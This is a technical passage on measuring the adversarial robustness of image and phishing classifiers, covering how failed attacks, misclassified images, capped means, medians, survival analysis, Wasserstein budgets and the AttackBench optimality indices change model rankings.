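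Carlini also suspects that some failures in DEEPSEC came from its software. The DEEPSEC paper reports a 30.4% success rate for FGSM on an undefended MNIST network. When he ran the platform's published code, he got 38.3%, and another library's version of FGSM reached 61% on the same network. If he is right, the quality of the code partly determined which images entered the averages.

He also argues that attacks with no budget, such as C&W, should always succeed eventually, so studies should report the distance these attacks needed and not their success rate. By that argument, a failed run of such an attack is a reason to suspect the attack before crediting the model.

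### What to enter for a failed attack

If failed attacks stay in the average, they must be assigned a value. The table shows five choices of that value for model A with a cap of 1.0, before and after the defence that moved two images beyond the cap.

| Treatment of failures | A | A with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Enter zero | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Enter the largest distance found on another image | 0.68 | 0.50 |
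| Enter the cap | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Enter infinity | infinite | infinite |

Only the fourth choice gives the defended model a higher score. Infinity is the most cautious value to record for a failed attack, but a single failure then makes the mean infinite and therefore useless.

The third choice, averaging only successful attacks, does little harm when attacks fail on only 4% of images, as in the test by Siedel and colleagues. When half the attacks fail, as with the defended A, the reported mean drops from 1.0 to 0.6 because the defence has also removed the largest distances from the successful attacks.

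Software can count failed attacks as zero by accident. HEART, an extension of IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, has a metric that averages the size of the change over every image, whether or not the attack worked. If an attack fails and returns the original image, the failure counts as zero. If it returns its last attempt instead, the failure counts as the size of that attempt, which for FGSM is typically close to the budget.

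Another HEART metric is a curve for each class, showing the share of successful attacks whose found distance is above each threshold. It leaves out failed attacks. If A's ten images all belonged to one class, the curve at 0.5 would be at 43% before the defence, since three of the seven successes are above 0.5, and would fall to 20% with the defence. A's robust accuracy at 0.5 is 60% in both cases.

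The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.metrics* module has a function called "empirical robustness", which runs a chosen attack and returns one average. According to the documentation, this average is equivalent to the minimal perturbation an attacker needs to succeed. The documentation doesn't specify how failed attacks enter the average, so a user can't interpret the result without checking the code of the installed version.

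A function with the same name in Holistic AI's source code for binary classification metrics keeps only the inputs whose prediction changed and returns 0.0 if there are none. A model whose prediction changes on only one image, at distance 0.9, therefore gets a score based on 0.9, while a model whose predictions never change gets 0.0, the worst possible score.

It is safer to report the numbers of successful and failed attacks alongside the mean distance over successes. The package described in *Robustness metrics* does this for L2 distance, so readers can account for the failures that the mean leaves out.

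### Why the median copes with failures

The median depends only on the middle of the sorted list. With a cap of 1.0, A's three failures count as infinity and come last among its ten distances. The fifth and sixth distances are 0.6 and 0.8, so the median is 0.7, the same as without a cap. Whenever the attack succeeds on more than half of the images, the median is finite and doesn't depend on how far away the failures are. It is also an upper bound on the true median.

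Brendel and colleagues took the median over all tested images for this kind of attack. Their plots of median distance against the number of queries to the network omit the line where the attack succeeded on fewer than half the images, and show a fainter line where it succeeded on fewer than 99%. Their tables have blanks where an attack found too few adversarial examples for a score. The defended A would get a blank because exactly half the attacks fail, so the two middle entries are 0.6 and an unknown distance above 1.0.

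Taking the median over only the successful attacks removes this protection. For A, that median falls from 0.5 before the defence to 0.4 after it, the same reversal as with the mean.

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, study classifiers that recognise fraudulent websites from features such as the links on a page or the age of its domain. They measure the cost of the edits an attacker needs rather than Euclidean distance. Easy edits cost 1 or 2 units, and edits that take weeks, such as building up web traffic, cost 4 or 8. An exact search finds the successful set of edits with the lowest total cost, up to a budget of 18, and returns infinity if there is none.

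They then tried a stricter version in which attackers can't make the slow features look fully legitimate. With a reduced set of eight features, 17% to 19% of the fraudulent sites became impossible to disguise within the budget for three of the four classifier types. The median cost, which they computed over only the remaining sites, stayed at 2.

The median would have been 2 even if the failures had been included at infinity, because well over half of all the sites could still evade detection at a cost of 2 or less. The median doesn't reflect changes among the hardest inputs. In the same way, A's median would stay at 0.7 if a defence moved only the image at 1.0 beyond the cap. Allagan and colleagues do show the change in their survival curves, which plot the share of sites still detected at each budget. Under the stricter rules, the curves stop falling at about 18%.

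### The capped mean

Entering the cap for each failure gives the capped mean. Let s be the success rate, m the success-only mean and c the cap, and suppose no success lies beyond c. Out of N images, sN contribute m on average and the other (1 − s)N contribute c each, so

$$\text{capped mean}=s\,m+(1-s)\,c.$$

A's capped mean at c = 1.0 is 0.7 × 0.54 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.68. Every attack on B succeeds, and its capped mean equals its ordinary mean, 0.90. B now has the higher mean, although A's is higher without a cap. The capped mean is the area under the robustness–perturbation curve up to c, so it leaves out A's advantage beyond c.

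The ranking therefore depends on the cap. B stays ahead until c = 2.5, where both models score 0.90, and A leads at any larger cap. Two capped means are comparable only if they use the same cap.

With found distances, the capped mean is never lower than the true capped mean, because c is at least as large as any minimal distance capped at c. The success-only mean can be too low because it leaves out the hard images, or too high because the attack finds distances above the minimum for the images it breaks.

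The formula needs only figures that many papers print, so a reader can apply it to old tables. For FGSM on MNIST, the success-only means of Zhang and colleagues were 5.02 before adversarial training and 4.53 after. With a cap of 6, the capped means are about 5.1 and 5.8, so the trained network correctly ranks higher. It ranks higher with any cap above 5.12. The cap can't be below the largest distance found, which is at least 5.02, so the choice of cap hardly affects the order. For the retrained LeNet of Bastani and colleagues, the capped mean rises slightly, from 19.46 to 19.58 out of a possible 20.

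That last pair shows that when most attacks fail, nearly every entry is the cap, and the capped mean adds little to the success rate. A very large cap has a similar effect even with few failures. Allagan and colleagues report the area under the survival curve up to their budget, divided by the budget, which is the capped mean divided by its cap. Under the stricter rules, this ratio more than doubled for the three affected classifiers. Some of the printed values are lower than the formula allows, so the exact size of the increase is doubtful, but one would expect a large increase. If 18% of sites count as 18 units each, they contribute 3.2 units to the mean, about twice as much as the other 82% would at 2 units each.

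### Failed attacks as censored data

Medical statistics has long dealt with a similar problem. If a patient is still alive when a trial ends, the researchers know only that the survival time is longer than the trial. Statisticians call this observation censored, and they neither drop it nor treat the patient as having died on the last day. An attack that fails at cap c is censored in the same sense, because its found distance, if it had one, would be more than c.

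One way to use this information is to assume a shape for the distribution and find the version that best fits both the successes and the failures. If the distances follow an exponential distribution, the best-fitting mean is

$$\frac{\text{sum of found distances}+c\times\text{number of failures}}{\text{number of successes}}.$$

For A at c = 1.0, this gives (3.8 + 3.0)/7 = 0.97, close to the true mean of 1.0. With the defence, it rises to (2.0 + 5.0)/5 = 1.4, so it also moves in the right direction.

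The estimate for A is close partly by luck. It would still be 0.97 if A's farthest image lay at 35 instead of 3.5. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed exponential distribution, and B's distances, which are all 0.8 or 1.0, look nothing like one. With a cap of 0.9, the attack breaks five of B's images and the formula gives (4.0 + 4.5)/5 = 1.7, nearly twice B's true mean of 0.9.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies survival models to attacks on large language models, with the time until the model fails in place of a distance. Its accelerated failure time models have the form

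$$\log T=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon,$$

where T is the time to failure, μ depends on measured features of the case, σ sets the spread and ε is random noise (not a budget). If the noise follows a normal distribution, T is log-normal. That is also the shape that fitted most of the ordinary MNIST networks of Bosman and colleagues, so the same model would be a natural candidate for adversarial distances there, though less so for the networks they trained on adversarial examples.

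Statisticians can also use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which doesn't assume a shape for the distribution of distances. If every attack has the same cap, this estimate is the ordinary robustness–perturbation curve up to the cap. It becomes useful when attempts end at different distances, for example because a verifier runs out of time after proving one image robust up to 0.3 and another up to 0.5.

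Suppose four images have distances of 0.2, more than 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The curve estimates the fraction of images that have not yet failed at each distance. At 0.2, one of the four images fails and the curve drops to 3/4. The second image leaves the count at 0.3 without failing, so the curve stays at 3/4. At 0.4, one of the two remaining images fails and the curve drops by half to 3/8. It reaches zero at 0.6, when the last image fails. The area under the curve, which estimates the mean distance, is 0.425. Leaving out the second image would give a mean of 0.40, and treating its distance as exactly 0.3 would give 0.375.

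The method assumes that images with unfinished attempts are as robust as the others still in the count. This is doubtful for verifiers. When Carlini and colleagues ran exact searches on an ordinary MNIST network, the unfinished cases had clearly larger attack distances than the finished ones.

A patient who is alive at the end of a clinical trial is known to have survived that long. A failed attack doesn't give the same certainty, because the image may still have an adversarial example within the cap that the attack missed. Survival analysis can correct for the missing distances, but the result still describes what this particular attack would have found.

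### Images misclassified before the attack

Excluding failed attacks removes large distances from the average, while excluding images that the model misclassifies before any attack often removes small ones, since models tend to make mistakes near the decision boundary. If A misclassified its most fragile image, the one at 0.2, and a study dropped that image, A's mean would rise from 1.0 to 1.09.

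We can compare the conventions by adding two images to the test set. Classifier A misclassifies both, and a change of 0.3 would correct each prediction. Classifier B classifies both correctly, with a minimal adversarial distance of 0.3 for each.

| Treatment of misclassified images | Mean, A | Mean, B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out each model's own errors | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Use only images that both models classify correctly | 1.00 | 0.90 |
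| Enter zero | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Enter minus the distance that corrects the label | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Enter the distance to any change of label | 0.88 | 0.80 |

A's lead is largest in the first row, where A's average covers ten images and B's covers twelve, including the two hard ones left out of A's average. Assigning misclassified images a distance of zero gives the result that agrees with robust accuracy. Assigning them negative distances, as in Wu and Yu's workshop version, puts B ahead. The last row uses the convention of Fawzi and colleagues, under which worse errors improve the score, because A's mean rises the farther its two misclassified images lie from the boundary.

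The second row at least compares the models on the same images, though it ignores their errors. Allagan and colleagues used this approach, drawing 300 fraudulent sites that all four of their classifiers had detected. To check whether the restriction mattered, they repeated the measurement for each classifier on every site it had detected, whether or not the others had. The median cost was 2 for all four classifiers on both sets.

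## What can an attacker do when only the average distance is limited?

An average limit lets an attacker leave the hard inputs unchanged and use the saved distance to change others more. A per-input limit doesn't allow this, because distance left unused on one input can't be used on another.

Suppose the limit is 0.25 and the attacker knows the minimal distances for models A and B. With a per-input limit, the attacker breaks one of A's ten images, the one at 0.2, and none of B's. With an average limit, and unmoved images counted as zero, the attacker can move the ten images by a total of 2.5. Every broken image counts the same, so the best plan is to start with the nearest. On A, the attacker breaks the five nearest images, which takes 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.0, and the remaining 0.5 is not enough for the sixth, at 0.8. On B, the attacker breaks three images, which takes 2.4.

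To make every image fail under an average limit, the attacker needs a total distance equal to the sum of the minimal distances, so the limit has to reach their mean, which is 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B. Under a per-input limit, it has to reach their maximum, which is 3.5 for A and 1.0 for B. The mean and the maximum are therefore the smallest limits at which these two attackers can bring robust accuracy to zero. Even under an average limit, the model with the higher mean can do worse when the limit is smaller. At 0.5, the attacker breaks eight of A's images and six of B's.

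Counting each failed attack as zero distance produces a poor robustness score, but it gives the average distance the attacker uses. If an attack succeeds on a share s of the images, with a mean distance of m over those successes, it needs an average limit of only sm. For C&W on Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained ImageNet network, sm is about 6.1, slightly less than m.

### The distance between two datasets

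Researchers usually express such limits with the Wasserstein distance. In its simplest form, this is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set.

Take two one-pixel images with the same label and values 0.2 and 0.6. An attack changes the first to 0.7 and the second to 0.3, so it moves them by 0.5 and 0.3, or 0.4 on average. But there is a cheaper way to turn the values 0.2 and 0.6 into 0.3 and 0.7: move each up by 0.1. The Wasserstein distance is therefore 0.1. It compares the two datasets as wholes and ignores which altered image came from which original. The average found distance can be larger than the Wasserstein distance but never smaller. (For labelled data, a move that changes the label has infinite cost, so only images with the same label can swap places.)

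For N original images $x_i$ and N altered images $x'_i$, the Wasserstein distance of order p is

$$W_p=\left(\min_{\sigma}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|x'_{\sigma(i)}-x_i\|^p\right)^{1/p},$$

where σ runs over all ways of pairing originals with altered images. With p = 1 this is the mean length of the moves, and with p = 2 it is their root mean square. As p grows, the longest move dominates the sum, and at infinite order only the maximum matters.

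The attack on A's five nearest images moves them by 0.2 to 0.6 and leaves the other five in place. If the cheapest pairing matches each image with its own altered version, the size of this attack is 0.2 at order 1, 0.3 at order 2 and 0.6 at infinite order. The order also changes how much a limit of 0.25 allows:

| Limit on | Order | A's images broken at 0.25 | B's images broken at 0.25 | Limit that breaks all of A's | Limit that breaks all of B's |
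|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Root mean square | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1.36 | 0.91 |
| Maximum | infinite | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

A Wasserstein ball of radius δ contains every dataset within distance δ of the original, so there is one ball around the whole dataset instead of one around each image. Strictly speaking, it contains probability distributions, which can split an image's weight. The 0.5 left over from the attack on A is enough to move five eighths of the sixth image, as if the dataset held eight copies of it and the attacker moved five. The worst-case error is then 56.25% for A and 31.25% for B. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, credit this method to Ho-Nguyen and Wright, who showed that the attacker faces a fractional knapsack problem. Once the minimal distances are known, this is as easy as filling a bag of limited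 size with the best value when the last item can be cut to fit.

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* that some papers use a Wasserstein distance between a single image and its altered version. That is another way to measure the change to one image and does not involve averaging over a dataset.

### Training against a shared budget

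Ordinary adversarial training looks for network parameters θ that keep the loss ℓ low under the worst change to each training image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x',y;\theta)\right],$$

where P is the training data. Distributionally robust training uses a single Wasserstein ball around the data instead:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\ell(x,y;\theta)\right].$$

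Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, proved that the attacker in the second formula is at least as strong as the one in the first for the same ε, and equally strong at infinite order. The second attacker can copy anything the first one does, because if no image moves by more than ε, neither the mean nor the root mean square distance exceeds ε.

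Their training algorithm stores a separate budget for every training image. At each step it takes a small batch of images, pools their budgets, finds the most damaging joint change and records how much of the pool each image used. On MNIST, where every budget started at 0.1, the budgets spread out at order 2 and gathered around 0.1 as the order rose to 7, which the theory predicts.

Against an iterated FGSM attack with a per-input limit, ordinary adversarial training with that same attack gave the lowest error, lower than distributional training. Staib and Jegelka suggest that their algorithm may not have found the optimum, or that it traded some per-input robustness for resistance to the stronger attacker. The test also favoured ordinary training because it used the kind of limit that ordinary training prepares for.

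Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replaced the limit with a price. Their attacker may move an image any distance but pays γ per unit of cost, which they usually take to be the squared distance:

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_0,y)=\max_{x}\left[\ell(x,y;\theta)-\gamma\,\|x-x_0\|^2\right].$$

Each image is now a separate problem, with no shared budget. If the loss is smooth and γ is high enough, the expression in brackets has a single peak that gradient ascent finds quickly. Sinha and colleagues could therefore prove guarantees for training, but only for small to moderate robustness. Their theory doesn't cover networks with the common ReLU activation, which isn't smooth.

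The drawback is that the same penalty on distance leads to different average distances on different models. Suppose the attacker gains 1 for each broken image and loses 1.5 for each unit of plain distance. The attacker then breaks every image that needs a distance below 0.67, which is five of A's and none of B's. The average distance used is 0.2 on A and zero on B, so attacking both models with this penalty doesn't compare them at the same average limit.

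### Tests on RobustBench

Bai, He and colleagues (2023) observe in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* that even the papers that trained networks against distributional attackers had tested them with per-input attacks. They built an attack that stays within a given Wasserstein distance and ran it on networks from RobustBench, which then had 60 networks for L∞ and 20 for L2. The average they limit in their experiments is the root mean square distance (order 2).

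The attack extends projected gradient descent. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss for every image and moves each image by

$$\alpha\,\frac{\|g_i\|_*}{\Upsilon},\qquad \Upsilon=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{j}\|g_j\|_*^2},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient, $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the norm that matches the chosen distance (L2 for L2, L1 for L∞) and α is the step size. With gradient norms of 1 and 3, for instance, the two images move by 0.45α and 1.34α, and the root mean square is α. If the total change leaves the Wasserstein ball, the attack shrinks all the changes by the same factor. Finding the cheapest pairing would take too long, so Bai and colleagues pair each image with its own altered version, which can only overstate the attack's size.

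The choice of loss turned out to matter a great deal. Cross-entropy and DLR, a loss based on the gaps between a network's top scores, keep rising after an image has crossed the boundary, so the attack goes on spending distance on images that it has already broken. Bai and colleagues therefore set DLR to zero once the label is wrong and called the result ReDLR. These are the average accuracies on CIFAR-10:

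| Attack | L∞, budget 8/255 | L2, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, per-input limit | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Root-mean-square limit, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| Root-mean-square limit, DLR | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| Root-mean-square limit, ReDLR | 45.46% | 61.69% |

Staib and Jegelka's argument implies that no figure in the lower three rows should be higher than the one in the first row. Three of the six are, so those attacks wasted much of their budget. With the same nominal budget, ReDLR lowers the networks' accuracy by another 12 to 14 percentage points.

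The extra loss ranged from 6 to 22 percentage points at 8/255 across the L∞ networks that Bai and colleagues list, which was enough to reverse some rankings. For example, RobustBench's Wang2023Better_WRN-70-16 is more accurate than Gowal2021Improving_70_16_ddpm_100m under the per-input limit (70.69% versus 66.11%) but less accurate under the root-mean-square limit (55.17% versus 59.34%).

This reversal may come from the attack. AutoAttack broke 22.6% of the test images on each network within 8/255. Those images use at most 22.6% of the total squared distance that the root-mean-square limit allows, leaving at least 77%. Moving an image by 16/255 uses four times as much as moving it by 8/255, because the distances are squared, so the remainder is enough to move another 19% of the images by 16/255. If that many more images fail within that distance, the true accuracies are at most about 51%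 for the Wang network and 47% for the Gowal network, and at those figures the Wang network would be ahead again.

Bai and colleagues' own check also showed that their attack could be improved. They ran a C&W attack on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images and used the root mean square of its L∞ distances, 0.000711, as the budget for their attack. Their attack broke 934 of the images, whereas C&W had broken all 1,000 with that root mean square distance. Their attack took about 50 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for C&W, but it ran on a newer processor.

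They also derived a fast estimate, computed only from the gradients, of the lowest accuracy an attacker could reach. It is reliable for small budgets, but at a per-input limit of 8/255 it was higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack for some networks, so it was not a true lower bound for them.

### Later attacks and fine-tuning

Le and colleagues separate two steps that the 2023 attack performs at once. They first search for misclassified images near each original, then choose which images to alter within the budget, splitting one if necessary. Applying the second step to the altered images from the 2023 attack lowered the measured accuracy at order 2. Their own search lowered it further on every network they tested at that order, and in less time. The 2023 accuracies are therefore best read as upper bounds.

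Le and colleagues also question the training objective. Cross-entropy depends on how confident a network is as well as whether it is right, so the network with the lower worst-case loss may make more errors. Suppose there are two labels and ten images, and no attack within the budget can change the scores. One network gets all ten right, each by a lead of 0.1, and its average cross-entropy is 0.64. Another gets nine wrong by 0.01 and one right by 10, and its average is 0.63. Le and colleagues prove that such conflicts are possible for cross-entropy at every order, including the infinite order of ordinary adversarial training. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower error under their attack had the higher cross-entropy.

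Training seems to improve robustness to a shared budget. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Bai, He and colleagues took five networks that already resisted per-input attacks and trained them for up to 20 more epochs against the root-mean-square attack. The table gives the networks' accuracies before and after this extra training, with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

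| Original training data | No attack | Per-input limit | Root-mean-square limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2019 network) | 84.9 → 83.7% | 57.1 → 60.0% | 43.0 → 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 only (2024 network) | 86.5 → 85.4% | 60.1 → 62.1% | 43.8 → 53.4% |
| Extra photographs | 89.5 → 85.9% | 66.4 → 63.4% | 51.0 → 52.1% |
| 20 million synthetic images (first network) | 92.2 → 88.9% | 70.9 → 68.7% | 53.2 → 58.0% |
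| 20 million synthetic images (second network) | 92.4 → 91.5% | 70.6 → 69.2% | 52.1 → 55.9% |

All five networks improved under the root-mean-square limit but lost some accuracy on unaltered images. The three networks previously trained on extra data also became less robust to the per-input attack, possibly because the additional training used only the original 50,000 images. The gains may be partly specific to the attack, since training and testing used versions of the same attack.

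### A guarantee for the average

The certificate of Kumar and colleagues depends only on the average distance. They add random noise to each input before classifying it, once per input. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, moving an image by an L2 distance d lowers its chance of a correct label by at most

$$\psi(d)=\operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{d}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

This curve flattens as d grows, so for a given average distance, the bound on the total loss is largest when every image moves equally far. Accuracy over the whole dataset therefore can't fall by more than ψ of the average distance. With σ = 1 and an average limit of 0.25, the loss is at most about 10 percentage points, however the attacker divides the distance among the images. The noise itself also lowers accuracy, and the guarantee limits only the further fall from the accuracy on noisy images.

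### Real attackers and convenient ones

An average limit is realistic when the attacker has one limited resource to spread across all inputs. For example, someone with a hundred fraudulent websites and a fixed number of working hours to disguise them would do well to start with the easy ones. The attacker doesn't need to see every input in advance. On model A, attacking every image that needs a distance of at most 0.6 and skipping the rest uses an average distance of 0.2 per image, whatever order the images arrive in.

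Natural changes can also be uneven in size. Kumar and colleagues give the example of lighting and weather, which alter some photographs much more than others. They certify accuracy under shifts in colour and brightness as well as under attacks. The 2025 paper *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* applies both kinds of limit in finance, to networks that choose trades to offset risk. The main worry there is that the market will behave differently from the training data, which can happen without an attacker.

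The average is a poor limit when the purpose is to keep each change too small to notice, because an attacker can leave nine images untouched and visibly distort the tenth. If the limit allows a large enough change to one image, the attacker can even replace it with a picture of something else. On MNIST, at least half of the digits can be turned into a different digit within an L2 distance of 9. An average limit of 0.5 would therefore let an attacker replace about one digit in 18, and even a perfect reader would "misclassify" those by the original labels. The same limit on the order-2 mean would allow this for only about one digit in 320.

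The attacker can also be used purely to reason about unseen data. Staib and Jegelka note that if the true distribution lies within $\varepsilon_1$ of the training set, training against a Wasserstein budget of $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ also covers per-input attacks of size $\varepsilon_2$ on new images. However, $\varepsilon_1$ may be large. Bai and colleagues cite a general bound on the expected distance between a sample of N images and the distribution it came from. For images with n pixel values, the bound shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/n}$. For CIFAR-10, with N = 50,000 and n = 3,072, that factor is 0.996, so the bound is less than half a percent smaller for 50,000 images than for one. The true distance may shrink faster because real photographs fill only a small part of pixel space, and some results avoid the dependence on n under further assumptions.

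## Which figures should a robustness study report?

For attacks without a preset radius, Carlini and colleagues recommend a plot of success rate against distance. If a study can report only one number, they consider the mean or median distance the most useful. The success rate alone wouldn't distinguish between models, because without a limit on distance it should be 100% for all of them.

The plot takes little extra work. With a minimum-norm attack, one only has to sort the distances. If the attack uses a fixed budget, one can use binary search to find the smallest budget that works on each image.

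The guidelines don't specify whether to report the mean or the median adversarial distance, but the choice can change which model ranks as more robust. Model A has the higher mean, but model B has the higher median.

The advice also assumes that the attack succeeds on every image. Cinà and colleagues checked this for AttackBench by running 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with at most 2,000 passes through the network per image and no limit on distance. Many implementations failed on some images. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's version of DeepFool succeeded on 84.9% of images, and Foolbox's version of the BB attack succeeded on 38.3%. For such runs, the guidelines allow a study to cap the distance and count anything larger as a failure, as long as it states the cap.

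### Crossing curves in published comparisons

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, examined why papers that compare the same attacks reach opposite conclusions. One reason is that the attacks' curves of success rate against distance cross. On CIFAR-10, the curves of iterated FGSM and its momentum version cross close to 100% success. The momentum version succeeds more often at distances below the crossing and less often above it, so two papers that each pick one distance can disagree without either making a mistake. Most of the attack papers in their survey compared results at one or a few points. Twelve papers drew curves but did not summarise them with a number.

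Wu and colleagues propose stating a range of distances, dividing it into equal parts, keeping the attack's best result in each part and computing the area under the resulting curve. This area is another form of average. Success rate is one minus robust accuracy, so the area under a success curve from zero to c is c minus the capped mean, in which distances above c count as c. Their objection therefore applies to comparisons at a single distance, and not to the guidelines' preference for a mean.

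The choice of range can still change which attack has the larger area. Suppose one attack finds a distance of 0.5 on half the images and 2.0 on the rest, while another finds 1.0 on every image. Over the range from 0 to 1.0, the first attack has the larger area, 0.25 against zero. Over the range from 0 to 3.0, the second does, 2.0 against 1.75.

Defences cross too. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, measured eight CIFAR-10 models and printed both a median L∞ distance and the accuracy at 8/255, which is about 0.031. These are four of the models under iterated FGSM:

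| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Median L∞ distance | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (adversarial training) | 84.9% | 0.037 | 56.8% |
| PGD-AT (adversarial training) | 87.3% | 0.030 | 48.3% |
| RSE (random noise) | 86.1% | 0.018 | 23.5% |
| Convex (provable defence) | 66.3% | 0.016 | 34.3% |

RSE has a higher median than Convex, but its accuracy goes from 20 points higher with no attack to 11 points lower at 8/255. TRADES beats PGD-AT on both measures of robustness, but its curve is below PGD-AT's at a budget of 0.15. Dong and colleagues advise researchers to make the curves their main result.

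### The attack frontier and the Attack Optimality Index

A curve or mean computed from the distances an attack finds still includes the attack's excess over the minimum adversarial distances. Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench to measure that excess, and Scionis and colleagues later extended the method to rank models.

The method starts from the attack frontier, the smallest distance that any attack in a pool finds for each image. Carlini and colleagues had already recommended combining attacks image by image, partly to prevent claims that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y.

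Next comes the area under each attack's robustness–perturbation curve, from zero up to M, the largest distance on the frontier. The Attack Optimality Index (AOI) of an attack is then

$$\text{AOI}=\frac{\rho(0)\,M-\text{area of the attack}}{\rho(0)\,M-\text{area of the frontier}},$$

where ρ(0) is the model's accuracy before any attack. An attack that breaks nothing within M has an area of ρ(0)M and scores 0. An attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 1. Averaging an attack's scores over several models gives its global score.

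No attack in AttackBench reached a global score of 100%. On CIFAR-10 the best was 92.9% under L2 and 97.6% under L∞. The software made a large difference. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% under L1 in the original code and 25.6% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The toolbox starts the attack from five random points instead of one, which used up the permitted passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. This problem barely showed in the success rates, which were 98.8% for the toolbox and 100% for the original code. On ImageNet under L2, the original code scored only 36.2%, against 95.9% for another library that uses a different loss by default. A mean distance "under APGD" is therefore hard to interpret unless the study names the library and its settings.

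### How much one image can move the indices

Because the area ends at the largest frontier distance, a single resistant image sets the scale of the AOI. This is easier to see if we write the index as a sum over the correctly classified images, with $d_i$ for the attack's distance and $d_i^{*}$ for the frontier's:

$$\text{AOI}=\frac{\sum_i\left(M-\min(d_i,M)\right)}{\sum_i\left(M-d_i^{*}\right)}.$$

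Suppose the frontier consists of model A's exact minimal distances, and an attack finds distances 20% too long for every image. The table shows the attack's score when only the farthest image changes.

| Farthest image of A | AOI of the attack |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 86% |
| 3.5 | 95% |
| 35 | 99.6% |

The attack overshoots by 20% in every row, so a score of 99% can mean that the attack is nearly optimal, or that one image is so far away that the errors on the others look small. Attacks on the same model have the same M, so comparing their scores is safer than interpreting one score on its own.

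The farthest image also adds nothing to either sum, since its frontier distance is M. In the earlier two-image example, the frontier is 0.4 and 0.6. The attack that found 0.4 and 1.6 scores 100%, although its second distance is far too long. The other attack found 1.2 and 0.6, and it scores 0% even though its second distance is the best in the pool. With a thousand images, ignoring one of them has very little effect on the score.

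The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of Scionis and colleagues behaves differently. For each image they take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves, which gives a defence frontier, and then divide:

$$\text{DOI}=\frac{\text{area of the model}}{\text{area of the defence frontier}}.$$

Each area here is computed up to the largest distance for any image and any model, so it equals the model's mean distance, with misclassified images counted as zero. The DOI's denominator is the same for all models, so the DOI ranks them exactly as their mean distances do. Scionis and colleagues correctly present the DOI as a ranking that needs no choice of ε, but ranking by the mean doesn't need one either.

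One image out of N therefore has the same influence as it has on a mean. Suppose the pool contains only models A and B, and A's five smallest distances belong to the images where B has 0.8. A's DOI is then 82% and B's is 74%. If A's farthest image were at 1.5 instead of 3.5, A's DOI would drop to 78% and B's would rise to 88%, although B has not changed. With 1,000 images, the same change in one image would lower A's mean by only 0.002.

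The DOI also shares two weaknesses of the mean. If the attacks fail on even one image, the defence frontier never reaches zero, so the DOI needs the same 100% success that the 2019 guidelines require. And if a defence hides its gradients, its measured distances are too long, which raises its own score and may lower other defences' scores by pushing up the frontier. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool of attacks, all gradient-based, can't evaluate such defences faithfully.

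### Thirty defences

Running the full pool on every new model would take a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues looked for small combinations of attacks that come close to the frontier. They measured computation in queries, counting each forward or backward pass as one. Starting with no attacks, their algorithm repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises the average AOI most per added query. They saved the combinations at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

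The combinations were built on 17 models and tested on 13 held-out defences, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, using 1,000 images each. The average AOI on the held-out models was within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the original 17, so the combinations weren't overfitted to those 17.

The comparison with AutoAttack is less clear. At 12,000 queries, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack's AOI on all 13 held-out models under L1, on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L∞. But AutoAttack returns no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Under L∞, the combination averaged 99.6% and AutoAttack 99.2%, and the straight lines could account for some of the difference. At the standard L∞ budgets, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13 models, and AutoAttack used fewer queries. At the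 standard L2 budgets, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13, with robust accuracy 1.5 percentage points lower on average.

They also re-ranked the models by accuracy under AutoAttack at each of these budgets, and 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places under L2. Some of those moves probably mean little. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5, the models in 9th to 13th place have accuracies between 65.8% and 64.2%, a gap of 16 images out of 1,000.

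The choice of norm can matter even more. The model with the highest DOI under L∞ ranked 16th under L2, and a model trained against L1 changes ranked third under L2 and 16th under L∞.

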